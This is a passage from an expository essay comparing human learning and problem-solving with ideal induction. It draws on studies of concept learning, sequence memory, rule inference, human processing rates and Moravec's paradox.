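If human induction approximates the ideal, people should find patterns with long descriptions harder to learn. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins tested people on categories of objects with three features. Jacob Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) describes and builds on their results.

Suppose the objects are black or white, triangular or square, and small or large. That makes eight objects, and each category contains four of them. If we ignore which feature plays which part, there are only six types of category. The table gives an example of each. Its last two columns show how many times features have to appear in a formula built from "and", "or" and "not".

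| Type | Example | Difficulty for people | Feldman's count | Shortest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Black objects | Easiest | 1 | 1 |
| II | Black triangles and white squares | Second | 4 | 4 |
| III | Small black objects and large triangles | Joint third | 6 | 4 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of: black, triangular, small | Joint third | 6 | 5 |
| V | Black objects except the large square, plus the large white square | Joint third | 6 | 6 |
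| VI | Objects with an odd number of: black, triangular, small | Hardest | 10 | 10 |

Feldman writes that his counts predict the order of difficulty precisely. But he used approximate methods to shorten the formulas, and two of the six can be made shorter. Type III needs only four mentions (small, black, large, triangular), as many as type II, although people find type III harder. Type IV needs five (black and either triangular or small, or else triangular and small). The correct counts never give an easier type a higher count than a harder one, but they no longer match the order of difficulty exactly.

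Feldman then tested 41 types of category, with three or four features, on 215 people. The objects were drawings of amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. For 10 to 20 seconds, a screen showed every amoeba, sorted into members and non-members of a species. The participants then classified the same amoebas one at a time. They made more mistakes when the species had a longer formula. They also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups, although swapping the groups doesn't change the formula's length. These two factors together explained about half the variation in accuracy.

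The participants had already seen the right answer for every amoeba, so they never had to generalise. An ideal learner with a perfect memory would have made no mistakes on any category. The experiment therefore shows that people remember compressible categories better, which is only indirect evidence about how they generalise. Chater's (2000) commentary, *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but asked how far it would extend beyond this restricted kind of concept. It seems to extend somewhat, since *Categorization Under Complexity* (Fass and Feldman, 2002) found that description length also gave a good account of how people learn two-dimensional categories, including very irregular ones.

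The counts also depend on the language. If we add the instruction "an odd number of", type VI needs only three mentions, while type III still needs four. Anyone who thought in that language should find type VI easier than type III, but people find it harder. So these results are at least as much evidence about which language people use as about whether they prefer simplicity.

### Remembering sequences

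In *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) adapted a language that their team had already used to describe paths around the corners of an octagon. Binary sequences have two positions instead of eight, so the language only needs instructions for staying, switching and repeating. A repeated part can itself contain repetitions. The complexity of a sequence is roughly the number of instructions in its shortest description, plus the number of digits needed to write how often they repeat.

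The participants heard a sequence of two tones, A and B, over and over, and had to notice when one tone changed. Among ten sequences of 16 tones, strict alternation and eight As followed by eight Bs each had a complexity of 6. The most irregular sequence had a complexity of 23, and people noticed only 41% of the changes in sequences that complex. Across the ten sequences, complexity had a correlation of 0.98 with a combined score for speed and errors.

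The effect was much weaker for shorter sequences. After allowing for how often each tone followed the other, Planton and colleagues found that each extra unit of complexity worsened the score by 52 milliseconds with 16 tones, 24 with twelve, 11 with eight and about 1 with six, which was indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that people can hold six tones in working memory without compressing them. Solomonoff induction prefers short descriptions at every length, whereas people apparently compress only when they would otherwise run out of memory. This fits better with the idea that people favor short descriptions because their memory is limited than with the idea that their outputs are close to those of Solomonoff induction.

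One rival measure, taken from the ideal itself, estimates a sequence's description length from how often small Turing machines produce it. For sequences of up to 12 tones, the only ones with available values, it predicted people's performance less accurately than the team's own language did. The measure rises steeply with length, from about 14–16 for six tones to 31–35 for twelve, whereas people did about as well on the twelve-tone AAAAAABBBBBB as on the six-tone ABAAAB.

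The language that fits better is not universal. It can describe any finite sequence, tone by tone if necessary, but it can't express a rule such as "play B at every prime-numbered position". People who know what a prime number is can follow that rule, so they must have other languages or a larger one. The experiment supports the idea that people compress sequences in a small language suited to repetition, but it doesn't show that they give some weight to every program.

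Planton and colleagues also changed the language after seeing some of the results. Listeners had found ABBAABABBAAB harder than its complexity score implied, possibly because the shortest description splits pairs of identical tones. A revised version that forbids such splits raises the complexity score of ABBAAB from 5 to 9, and it fitted the data best. The six-tone and eight-tone experiments used every suitable sequence, but the team picked the longer sequences itself and concedes that another measure might do better on a different selection.

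### Guessing rules from examples

*Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people do have to go beyond the evidence. Participants saw a list of numbers and typed what they thought a hidden rule would turn it into. They then saw the correct answer and went on to the next list, for 11 lists per rule. One rule turns 1, 3, 9, 7 into 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7, and nearly everybody got it within three examples. Another outputs the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. About half the participants never got that one.

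Rule and colleagues analysed 100 such rules. On average, people gave the right list 52% of the time, from 4% for the hardest rule to 87% for the easiest. The chance of typing a correct list at random is about one in 10^30. Of the 100 rules, 99 were learned by at least one person within eight trials, but only two were learned by everyone who tried them. Programming experience made little difference, with scores of 49% for people with none and 53% for people with a lot. The analysis left out 106 of the 498 participants, some for having fewer than ten correct answers, which could have inflated the scores. But accuracy was even higher in a repeat of the experiment that excluded only one person.

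Rule and colleagues gave the same task to several computer programs. The one most like Levin's search tries candidate rules roughly in order of length. It tried more than a million candidates per trial and still did no better than the weakest quarter of people. Another program, Fleet, takes a random walk through possible rules, favouring those that are short and fit the examples. With 500,000 steps per trial it performed about as well as people, but with 5,000 steps it did much worse.

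This is probably the best evidence in these experiments for the reading about close outputs. Fleet is a rough version of ideal induction in a small language, and people needed about as many examples as it did. But they can't have done half a million steps of search. The median response took 14.7 seconds, and a quarter of responses took longer than 29.5 seconds. At half a second per hypothesis, a person could consider only about 60 hypotheses in 29.5 seconds.

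To explain the difference, Rule and colleagues built a program called MPL, which can edit its hypotheses. It starts by storing the examples as a crude rule that only repeats them. It can then detect, for example, that each number in the input accounts for two numbers in the output, and replace everything that varies between the examples with a variable. It builds a rule out of the data instead of trying rules until one fits. MPL came close to human accuracy with 5,000 steps per trial, and with only 50 its accuracy was still within the range of individual people's.

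In terms of Levin's search, MPL has a better prior, because useful rules have shorter codes when some of their parts can be taken from the examples. This is compatible with the brain running a cut-down version of the ideal calculation, but not with a search that tries the shortest rules first in the original language. Rule and colleagues chose many of the problems to suit MPL's editing operations, which partly explains its success on them. MPL also failed completely on 12 rules that involve repeating a step along the list. These include adding up the numbers and reversing their order, which people got right well over half the time.

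### People on a test of universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure offers a more direct comparison, since AIXI has the highest possible score. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, turned a simplified version of the measure into a game for people. The player moves between three to nine coloured squares. Two other figures, called Good and Evil, each follow a fixed cycle of moves and leave positive and negative rewards respectively. The player doesn't know which figure is which and has to work out how to collect the positive rewards and avoid the negative ones. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and someone who moves at random can expect 0.

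Twenty students and staff from a university department played seven games each, 350 moves in all. Q-learning, a simple program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation, played them too. People's average score was 0.237, and Q-learning's was 0.259.

The difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that people and the program did equally well. From the published test statistic, the data are compatible with people being anywhere from about 0.09 worse to 0.05 better. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also gave the program an advantage by trying 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning in practice environments and keeping the best. But people could carry over what they had learned from one game to the next, while the program started afresh.

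The result shows that people have no large advantage over a very simple learner in small, unfamiliar worlds where little of their knowledge helps. The study doesn't calculate the best possible score, so an average of 0.237 could be close to the ideal or far below it.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they conclude that something is wrong with the test. They blame the weighting, which favours very simple environments and leaves hardly any room for social interaction or for building on earlier knowledge. We should be careful with this reply, because if we reject every test on which people do badly, no result could count against human generality. But there are independent reasons to doubt this test. The researchers did not generate the environments with a universal language, as the theory requires, and the movements of Good and Evil don't depend on what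 the player does. A game with nine squares and two such figures is also a very small sample of all computable environments.

### Predicting a random machine

Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI risk, expects people to do badly on a proper version of such a test. He argues in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* that, given a random complicated Turing machine, people would be "pretty hopeless at predicting its behaviour" and so would probably score very low on the scale of intelligence behind AIXI.

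People would be hopeless at this, but the ideal might not do much better for a long time. Take a machine with 100 internal states. Its table has 200 rules, each with one of four actions and one of 100 next states, so writing it out takes about 1,700 bits. If we see one binary symbol per step, then under Solomonoff's bound the ideal might do no better than guessing for roughly the first 1,700 steps. A person's failure to predict such a machine after watching it for 50 steps is therefore no reason to call their intelligence narrow.

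If she also had the table of rules, she could work out every step on paper, and even a faster thinker would have no general way to skip steps. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly argued that nothing with limited computing power could predict random Turing machines.

Armstrong's inference about the score has another problem. In Legg and Hutter's measure, a machine that takes 1,700 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−1700), so failing to predict it barely lowers the score. A low score has to come from failures in simple environments, which makes random complicated machines the wrong example. Armstrong replied to the commenter that, as far as he can tell, no measure of intelligence ranks people particularly high unless it is modelled on them. The game with Good and Evil gives this claim some support.

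A fairer version of his test would use small machines. A machine with four states and a rule for every case has eight rules of four bits each, or 32 bits. There are about 4.3 billion such machines, few enough for a computer to run every one and discard those that disagree with the observations. A computer doing this would be an ideal learner for that set of machines, and its total loss could never exceed 32 bits. If people still predicted poorly after thousands of observations, this would be a patterned problem that other learners can master and people can't. People could attempt the same elimination by hand, but it would take longer than a lifetime.

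### The best method a brain can run

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have turned the reading about limits into a theory that they call resource rationality. A brain can run only certain methods, and each takes time and effort. The resource-rational method is the one that maximises

expected benefit of its answers − expected cost of running it

Suppose a person can win one point by betting on the right one of two outcomes, and her knowledge implies a 70% chance of the first. She doesn't know this probability directly. She can only imagine what might happen, with a 70% chance of imagining the first outcome each time. If she imagines one case and bets on it, she wins 58% of the time. If she bets on the outcome she imagines most often, she wins 61% of the time with three cases and 63% with five. If the effort of imagining each case is equivalent to losing 0.02 points, she does best to imagine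 one case. If it is equivalent to losing 0.01 points, she does best to imagine five.

Betting after imagining a single case wins less often than the ideal, which would always bet on the first outcome and win 70% of the time. It is still the best choice for a person with this brain when imagining each case takes the higher amount of effort. The theory therefore needs separate evidence of how much effort thinking takes. If the experimenter can set that amount after seeing how long people think, almost any amount of thought will look optimal.

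The theory can explain some known errors, such as people's tendency to change their minds too little when they get new evidence. Suppose one bag contains 70% red chips and another 30%, with the rest blue, and someone draws eight red and four blue chips from one of them, putting each chip back. If both bags were equally likely at the start, the probability that it is the first bag is about 97%, but a cautious person might say 75%. *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2025) derives an updating rule for agents with limited computing power and finds that they should also give new evidence less than its full weight. A departure from the ideal can therefore be evidence that limited computing power causes the error, but only if the size of the error changes with the available resources as the theory predicts.

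In 2020, Griffiths applied the same idea to human intelligence as a whole, arguing that three limits shape the problems human minds have to solve. People have limited time, so they must learn from few examples, which requires strong inductive biases. They have limited computation, so they must break large problems into parts and decide what to attend to. And they can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they need language, teaching and a culture that accumulates what earlier generations learned.

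This account explains why a general learner in a human body would learn some things faster than others, but it explains less about which things those would be. A short life is a reason to learn something quickly, but it doesn't explain why people learn faces quickly and not strings of digits. Explaining that also requires knowing which problems people and their ancestors met most often.

### When approximation is also intractable

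Psychologists who use Bayesian models often accept that the exact calculations are too slow for a brain and say that the brain approximates them. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) shows that appealing to approximation does not by itself solve this problem.

Their example is the search for the most probable explanation. The input is a set of observations, a set of true-or-false hypotheses, and a network that specifies how the observations and hypotheses depend on one another. The output is the most probable combination of true and false hypotheses, given the observations. With 50 hypotheses there are about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, and checking a million per second would take nearly 36 years.

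A cleverer method might exist, but the problem is NP-hard. This means, roughly, that a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a large family of other problems, including the travelling salesman problem, for which nobody has found one. Kwisthout and colleagues cite proofs that two easier versions are also NP-hard: finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest, and finding any combination whose probability is above some fixed level, however low.

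These proofs concern methods that have to work on every possible network, and some networks are much easier than others. If the dependencies nearly form a tree, without large tangles of loops, a computer can find even the exact answer quickly. Kwisthout and colleagues think approximate methods often do well in practice because people test them on problems that are already easy. They want psychologists to say which restrictions make a calculation feasible and check whether the problems people face meet them.

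So unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions, a brain can't quickly come close to the best explanation on every network, and the reading about close outputs can't hold in general. A brain could still do so on some classes of network and fail or take extremely long on others, which roughly matches the claim about speed. As Li and Teng's result on approximations showed, a predictor can also do well on average while failing badly in rare cases, and the hard networks might be rare in ordinary life.

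"People approximate the ideal" can also be true if it means that they reason as well as their limits allow. But we would then learn almost nothing from it about how well they reason, because the best method a brain can run may still be a poor one. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues have suggested how explanations on which people behave "as if" they were rational could meet the feasibility requirement, but someone would still have to show case by case that human problems have the right structure.

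### How to test a mental language

The category, sequence and list experiments each use a different language, chosen by the researchers. This is a serious worry because, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, every prior is a preference for simplicity in some language. There are about 2^525 ways to order 100 rules by difficulty, so a language with 525 bits of adjustable detail could in principle reproduce any of them. Rule and colleagues acknowledge that all their programs would probably do much better if the language contained the hidden rules as ready-made instructions.

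A test that answered the worry would have four steps:

1. Fix the language, including the cost of every instruction, using one set of tasks.
2. Choose new tasks of a different kind on which rival languages disagree about which problems are harder.
3. Publish predictions before anyone attempts these tasks. They should include how many examples people will need, as well as the order of difficulty.
4. Compare the results with those of an ideal learner that has the same language and examples, and with simpler accounts on which people only remember examples or count how often one item follows another.

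The second step is important because most measures of complexity agree on most problems. Planton and colleagues also recommend looking for the rare sequences on which the models make opposite predictions. Their study partly completed the first two steps by applying a language designed for positions on an octagon to tones, where it worked well for long sequences. But it predicted only how hard a sequence is to remember, and they devised the best-fitting version after collecting the data.

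The results could count against the claim about method in two ways. People might consistently learn problems with long descriptions before those with short ones. Or they might follow the predicted order but need, say, fifty examples where the ideal learner with the same language needs three. In the second case they would share the ideal learner's preference for simplicity but use data much less efficiently. If every new kind of task needed its own language, description length would only summarise what people had already done.

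## Where people are fast, slow or stuck

If somebody does badly on a problem, it helps to ask what would happen if she had more time or a pencil. Poor performance comes in three kinds:

- Slow but successful: she gets the answer, but takes far longer than some other solver.
- Stuck in the head: she fails unaided, but succeeds with paper, training or enough time.
- Hard for every known solver: she fails, and so does everyone and everything else.

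Cryptographic hash functions are hard for every known solver to reverse. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string that looks random. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 256 bits. Anyone who can follow rules can calculate it by hand, but slowly. The programmer Ken Shirriff did one of its 64 rounds with pencil and paper in 2014 in just under 17 minutes, so at that rate the hash of a short message would take about 18 hours.

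Going backwards from the hash to a message that produces it is much harder. No published method does much better than trying one message after another, which would take about 10^77 attempts. A computer making a billion trillion attempts per second would need more than 10^48 years.

People's failure to invert SHA-256 is not evidence of a specifically human limit, because no other solver does better. Somebody could build a device that answers correctly for one particular hash by storing the message inside it, but the device would only repeat what its builder knew. The classification could also change, because nobody has proved that SHA-256 is hard to invert. If someone discovered a fast method, a person with enough paper could follow it too.

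None of the three kinds shows that human intelligence is narrow. Showing that would require a problem that another solver can master but people can't, even with paper, training and time.

### Pictures and routes

In *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) showed people unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to respond if they saw an animal. On average, they were right 94% of the time. The median response took 445 milliseconds, including the time to move a hand. Scalp electrodes detected a difference in brain activity between pictures with and without animals after only about 150 milliseconds.

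A neuron takes roughly ten milliseconds to collect its inputs and pass on a signal, so there was time for perhaps fifteen steps in a row. The brain manages with so few because it does many things at once in each step. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that the eye sends a million signals to the brain in parallel, and that the first visual area of the cortex has about 10,000 modules, each with about 100,000 neurons, working on separate patches of the image.

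People are also quick at finding a short route through a set of points, which sounds much harder. In *Human Performance on the Traveling Salesman Problem* (1996), James MacGregor and Tom Ormerod gave people sheets with 10 or 20 dots and asked them to draw the shortest round trip through all of them. With 20 dots there are about 61 quadrillion possible trips. The trips people drew were typically about 1% longer than the shortest.

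Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006) extended the test to 120 dots, where people's trips were about 11% longer than the shortest possible. They found that solution time grew roughly in proportion to the number of dots. So 120 dots take about twelve times as long as 10, although the number of possible trips rises from 181,440 to about 10^196.

People probably rely heavily on vision to solve these problems. The shortest trip never crosses itself, and it visits the dots on the outer boundary in their order around it, so anyone who can see the outline already has part of the answer. Another account, by Graham, Joshi and Pizlo (2000), is that people see clusters first, plan a rough trip between them, and then fill in the details. Both accounts depend on seeing the dots, so these results may not hold when people are given a table of distances instead.

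LeCun listed route planning among the things people are terrible at, which is too harsh for these puzzles but reasonable if people are compared with computers. Johnson and McGeoch (1997), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, report that always going to the nearest unvisited point gives trips about 25% longer than the shortest possible on random maps. A simple method that keeps replacing pairs of links with shorter pairs gets within about 5%. People's trips through 120 dots fall between the two, and a computer can run either method in a fraction of a second.

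Finding a good trip is also a different problem from finding one guaranteed to be the shortest. A standard exact method takes roughly 420 million steps for 20 dots, or about 13 years of work on paper at one step per second. So people can be fast or extremely slow on the same sheet of dots, depending on whether a trip close to the shortest is good enough.

### Working memory, multiplication and chess

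Long multiplication needs many more steps in a row than recognising an animal, and each step uses the results of earlier ones. Someone multiplying 4,738 by 6,152 in her head might start with 4,738 × 6,000 = 28,428,000 and add 4,738 × 100 to get 28,901,800. She then has to work out 4,738 × 50 while remembering that total, the 4,738 and the 2 she has yet to multiply by.

Nelson Cowan, in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), reviewed experiments that kept people from rehearsing or grouping items. He concluded that young adults can hold about three to five chunks in working memory, where a chunk is anything a person remembers as one unit. People can usually repeat about seven digits because they can rehearse them and group some.

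Adults recall a one-digit product such as 7 × 8 in about a second, so the sixteen products in the example would take about sixteen seconds if memory were no obstacle. Doing the multiplication on paper takes a minute or more, and most of the extra time is spent writing, carrying and adding. Many people who try it in their heads lose a digit and have to start again.

Training can greatly increase the number of digits a person can repeat. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student who practised repeating lists of digits for more than 230 hours. His span rose from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to store groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became a near-record time for the mile. But when the lists switched to consonants, he could repeat only about six, so his working memory was probably no bigger than before.

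In the most famous feat of mental multiplication, Shakuntala Devi multiplied two 13-digit numbers in 28 seconds in 1980, according to Guinness World Records. The school method would require 169 one-digit products, or about six per second, before any addition. Steven Smith, who wrote a history of mental calculators, found the time unbelievable. But even if she took several minutes, she did a calculation that most people could not do in their heads at all.

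People also have a separate limit on how many things they can relate to one another at once. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues asked academics and graduate students to interpret bar charts of statistical interactions. If coffee improves memory more in the morning than in the evening, that is a two-way interaction. If the gap between morning and evening is wider for old people than for young ones, the interaction is three-way, and if this age difference depends on how well people slept, it is four-way.

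This task suits the question because interpreting such an interaction requires considering all of its variables. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. With five-way interactions, the participants did no better than chance, although they were used to reading charts of this kind.

The problem is easy to solve with pen and paper. A bar graph of a five-way interaction between yes-or-no variables has 32 bars. We can subtract them in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get eight, and continue until we have a single number after 31 subtractions. Its sign shows which way the interaction goes. At five seconds each, the subtractions take less than three minutes. A person who does this gets the answer, though she may still not be able to picture how the five variables fit together.

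Chess, LeCun's favourite example of human weakness, also requires long chains of thought. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. Even grandmasters rarely considered more than about a hundred positions in around ten minutes. They searched hardly any deeper than strong amateurs, although later studies found a modest difference. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions per second, more than a billion times the grandmasters' rate. Zheng and Meister note that grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although following many lines at once would give a player a powerful advantage.

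Grandmasters could compete with such machines because they are very good at choosing which moves to consider. In terms of Levin's search, they give good moves a high weight and so need few trials. Programs can also search selectively. DeepMind's AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second when it beat the chess program Stockfish, which examined about 60 million, in matches DeepMind published in 2018.

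### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, two biologists at Caltech, argue that people process about 10 bits per second in nearly all their behaviour, including typing, playing Tetris and memorising cards. Bits here measure choice, so deliberately doing one of 1,024 equally likely things in a second counts as 10 bits.

Their main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript:

1. She types 120 words per minute, or two per second.
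2. At five characters per word, that is ten characters per second.
3. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information on average, which Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 by having people guess the next letter.
4. So she produces 10 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

Meister told The Transmitter that in the next second a typist could produce any one of about 1,000 different strings of letters. The calculation ignores how hard the typist hits each key, because that doesn't change the text. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which carry several bits each.

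To separate thinking from moving, and so check whether her fingers limit her speed, Zheng and Meister turn to people who inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. (Their text gives the exponent as 16, which seems to be a slip, since 65 bits is right for 19.) One champion inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second. He then needed only slightly longer to solve it, so his hands apparently did not slow his brain much.

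The other estimates are of the same order:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the right one of several buttons | about 5 |
| Tetris, expert level | about 7 |
| StarCraft, professional level | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects within half a second | 30–50 |

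The figure for pressing buttons dates from the early 1950s. As *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts, William Hick found that reaction time grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options. Each doubling of the options therefore adds one bit and about the same extra time, which is a fifth of a second at 5 bits per second.

The senses take in far more than this. Zheng and Meister estimate the capacity of the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye at 1.6 billion bits per second. The ratio of sensory input to behaviour is roughly 100 million to one, which they regard as perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would not be so big "if we could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel". He and Zheng tentatively suggest that we can't because nervous systems first evolved to steer an animal towards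 food. An animal is in only one place at a time, so it needs to choose only one direction.

#### Criticism of the estimate

The best-known objection is about movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in a published comment that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of the body. They think this control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei had earlier called the finding on conscious tasks "airtight" but expected much higher rates if one counted processes such as walking.

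The two sides are partly counting different things. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of someone turning one face of a Rubik's cube. Choosing the turn counts towards the 10 bits per second. Positioning the fingers, adjusting the grip and correcting by touch do not, because they all serve the same choice. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the brain still has to do this work, and does it fast. Jiang also points out that the estimates come from observed behaviour, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans inside the head.

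Even for deliberate behaviour, the estimated rate depends on the unit counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites two estimates for speech, about 39 bits per second counted by sounds and about 13 counted by words. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how unpredictable their stimuli were and how long people saw them, and estimated a lower figure, 3 to 4 bits per second, for the limit of cognitive control. A range of 3 to 50 would describe the evidence better than 10, although it is still tiny compared with a billion.

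Zheng and Meister also consider whether the brain can learn from its senses without sending the information through this bottleneck. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which partly rewired their visual cortex. The stripes restricted the edges they saw to about 40 of the possible 180 degrees, which is only about 2 bits of information (log₂(180/40)). This calculation is a good answer for simple statistics like the angle of edges, which are much the same everywhere in the visual field, but it is less convincing for everything else an animal might learn by looking around.

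#### What the estimate does not measure

The estimate's main drawback for the claim about speed is that it barely helps identify which problems people solve quickly. Two random four-digit numbers together contain about 26 bits. At 10 bits per second, a person needs less than three seconds to take them in and about as long to give an eight-digit answer. But multiplying them takes her a minute or more, nearly all of it spent on intermediate steps that the estimate does not count.

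Recognising an animal in a photograph was beyond every computer at the time of Thorpe's experiment, yet people doing it had a low bit rate. A yes-or-no answer that is right 94% of the time carries about 0.67 bits, so at 445 milliseconds per answer, they produced only 1.5 bits per second. By this measure, they were several times slower than a typist.

The estimate is more useful as a limit on learning. Someone who absorbed 10 bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping would take in about 32 billion bits, which is less than 4 gigabytes. A brain with 10^15 bits of storage could hold an arbitrary table with 49 on/off inputs, but in a century at 10 bits per second a person could learn one with at most 34. If Zheng and Meister are right, time limits how much patternless material people can learn far more than storage does.

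### Moravec's paradox

People are fast when the brain can do many steps in parallel and slow when it must do them one after another. This doesn't explain why the brain has parallel machinery for seeing and walking but none for multiplication. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, proposed an answer in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He had noticed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and draughts but not one-year-olds at perception and movement.

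His explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built these skills into large parts of the brain. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it. On this account, reasoning is not especially difficult in itself; "it just seems so when we do it". In the terms of Levin's search, evolution has given solutions to the old problems short codes and fast hardware, while the new problems still need a slow general method.

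*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* separates two claims that now share the name "Moravec's paradox". Moravec's own claim was roughly that reasoning takes little computation while perception and movement take a lot. The popular version is that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa.

#### Which tasks went into it

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), argues that nobody has tested the popular version of the paradox. A fair test would sample all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. Instead, researchers talk about the tasks that interest them. They have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses or judging how bright an image is. They say little about tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered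 scripts.

A made-up example shows the effect of this selection. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy and hard for people and for AI. Knowing how hard a task is for people then doesn't help us predict how hard it is for AI. If we drop the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other. The paradox now seems to hold without exception, but only because we kept just the tasks that fit it.

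This is a strong objection to using the paradox to predict AI progress. It weakens Moravec's explanation of the human pattern much less, because that explanation doesn't depend on comparing people with computers. It implies that people should be faster at old tasks than at new ones, which we can check against the human measurements.

The age of a skill only partly explains how fast people are at it. People are fast at spotting animals and avoiding a fall, which are ancient skills, and slow at multiplication, which is recent. But reading is among the fastest activities in Zheng and Meister's table, even though writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for the brain to have evolved specifically for reading. Children spend years learning to read, and they can probably become so fast because reading uses a visual system that was already good at recognising small shapes. A new task can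 therefore become fast if practice turns it into something that older brain systems handle well. Long multiplication seems to stay slow because people have to remember so many intermediate results.

Narayanan has a different objection to the evolutionary argument. He suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a mind could have without the older abilities underneath it. The programs that impressed Moravec worked only in closed worlds with complete rules, such as a set of blocks to stack. Reasoning about ordinary life takes common sense, which was supposed to be hard for computers.

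#### AI progress in 2025 and 2026

Some recent results fit the popular version well. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score that hardly anyone could match. In January 2026, Narayanan could still list playing football as easy for people and hard for AI.

But the same Olympiad results fit poorly with Moravec's own claim that reasoning takes little computation. The programs he had in mind ran on 1970s computers, while the 2025 systems were enormous neural networks trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. There may be a way to do competition mathematics with little computation, but nobody has found it yet.

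Other tasks no longer fit the popular version. Object recognition used to be a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines. Narayanan notes that researchers stopped citing it after deep learning made rapid progress around 2012, using ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book. Self-driving cars, which depend on perception and movement, are already on public roads, and he considers them much safer than human drivers.

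Narayanan also wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law and science was "still very much unsolved". AI is changing quickly, so this may not stay true for long in every field. He suggests that the difficulty depends on whether a system can get immediate and accurate feedback, as it can in chess but not in legal argument. That would make mathematics, where a program can check a formal proof, an easier target than law. Whether such feedback is available has nothing to do with how long ago an ability evolved.

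Moravec's explanation accounts for much of the difference in human speed between perception and arithmetic, but not for what people can learn to do quickly. It is an unreliable guide to how hard problems are in themselves, because the difficulty of the same task for computers has changed within a few decades.

### Where each case belongs

Several problems appear more than once in the table because whether a person is fast, slow or stuck depends on what counts as an answer and on whether they have paper.

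| Problem | What people manage | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting an animal in a photograph shown for 20 milliseconds | 94% correct, in under half a second | Fast |
| Drawing a good round trip through 10 to 120 dots | About 1% to 11% longer than the best | Fast |
| Finding a trip through 20 dots that is certainly the shortest | About 13 years on paper | Slow but successful |
| Multiplying four-digit numbers on paper | A minute or more | Slow but successful |
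| Multiplying four-digit numbers mentally | Many people lose track, but training or paper helps | Stuck in the head |
| Repeating a list of 79 digits | About 7 without training, 79 after 230 hours of it | Stuck in the head |
| Interpreting a five-way interaction | No better than chance by eye, 31 subtractions on paper | Stuck in the head |
| Examining chess positions | About 100 in ten minutes, against Deep Blue's 200 million per second | Slow but successful |
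| Playing chess perfectly | Nobody knows what perfect play is | Hard for every known solver |
| Calculating a SHA-256 hash | About 18 hours on paper | Slow but successful |
| Finding a message that produces a given SHA-256 hash | No practical method exists | Hard for every known solver |

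## The same problem in familiar and unfamiliar forms

The form of a problem affects how quickly people solve it, even when the answer and the available tools stay the same. In one game, two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Suppose you hold 8 and 2, your opponent holds 5 and 4, and it is your turn. Most people would have to think for a while.

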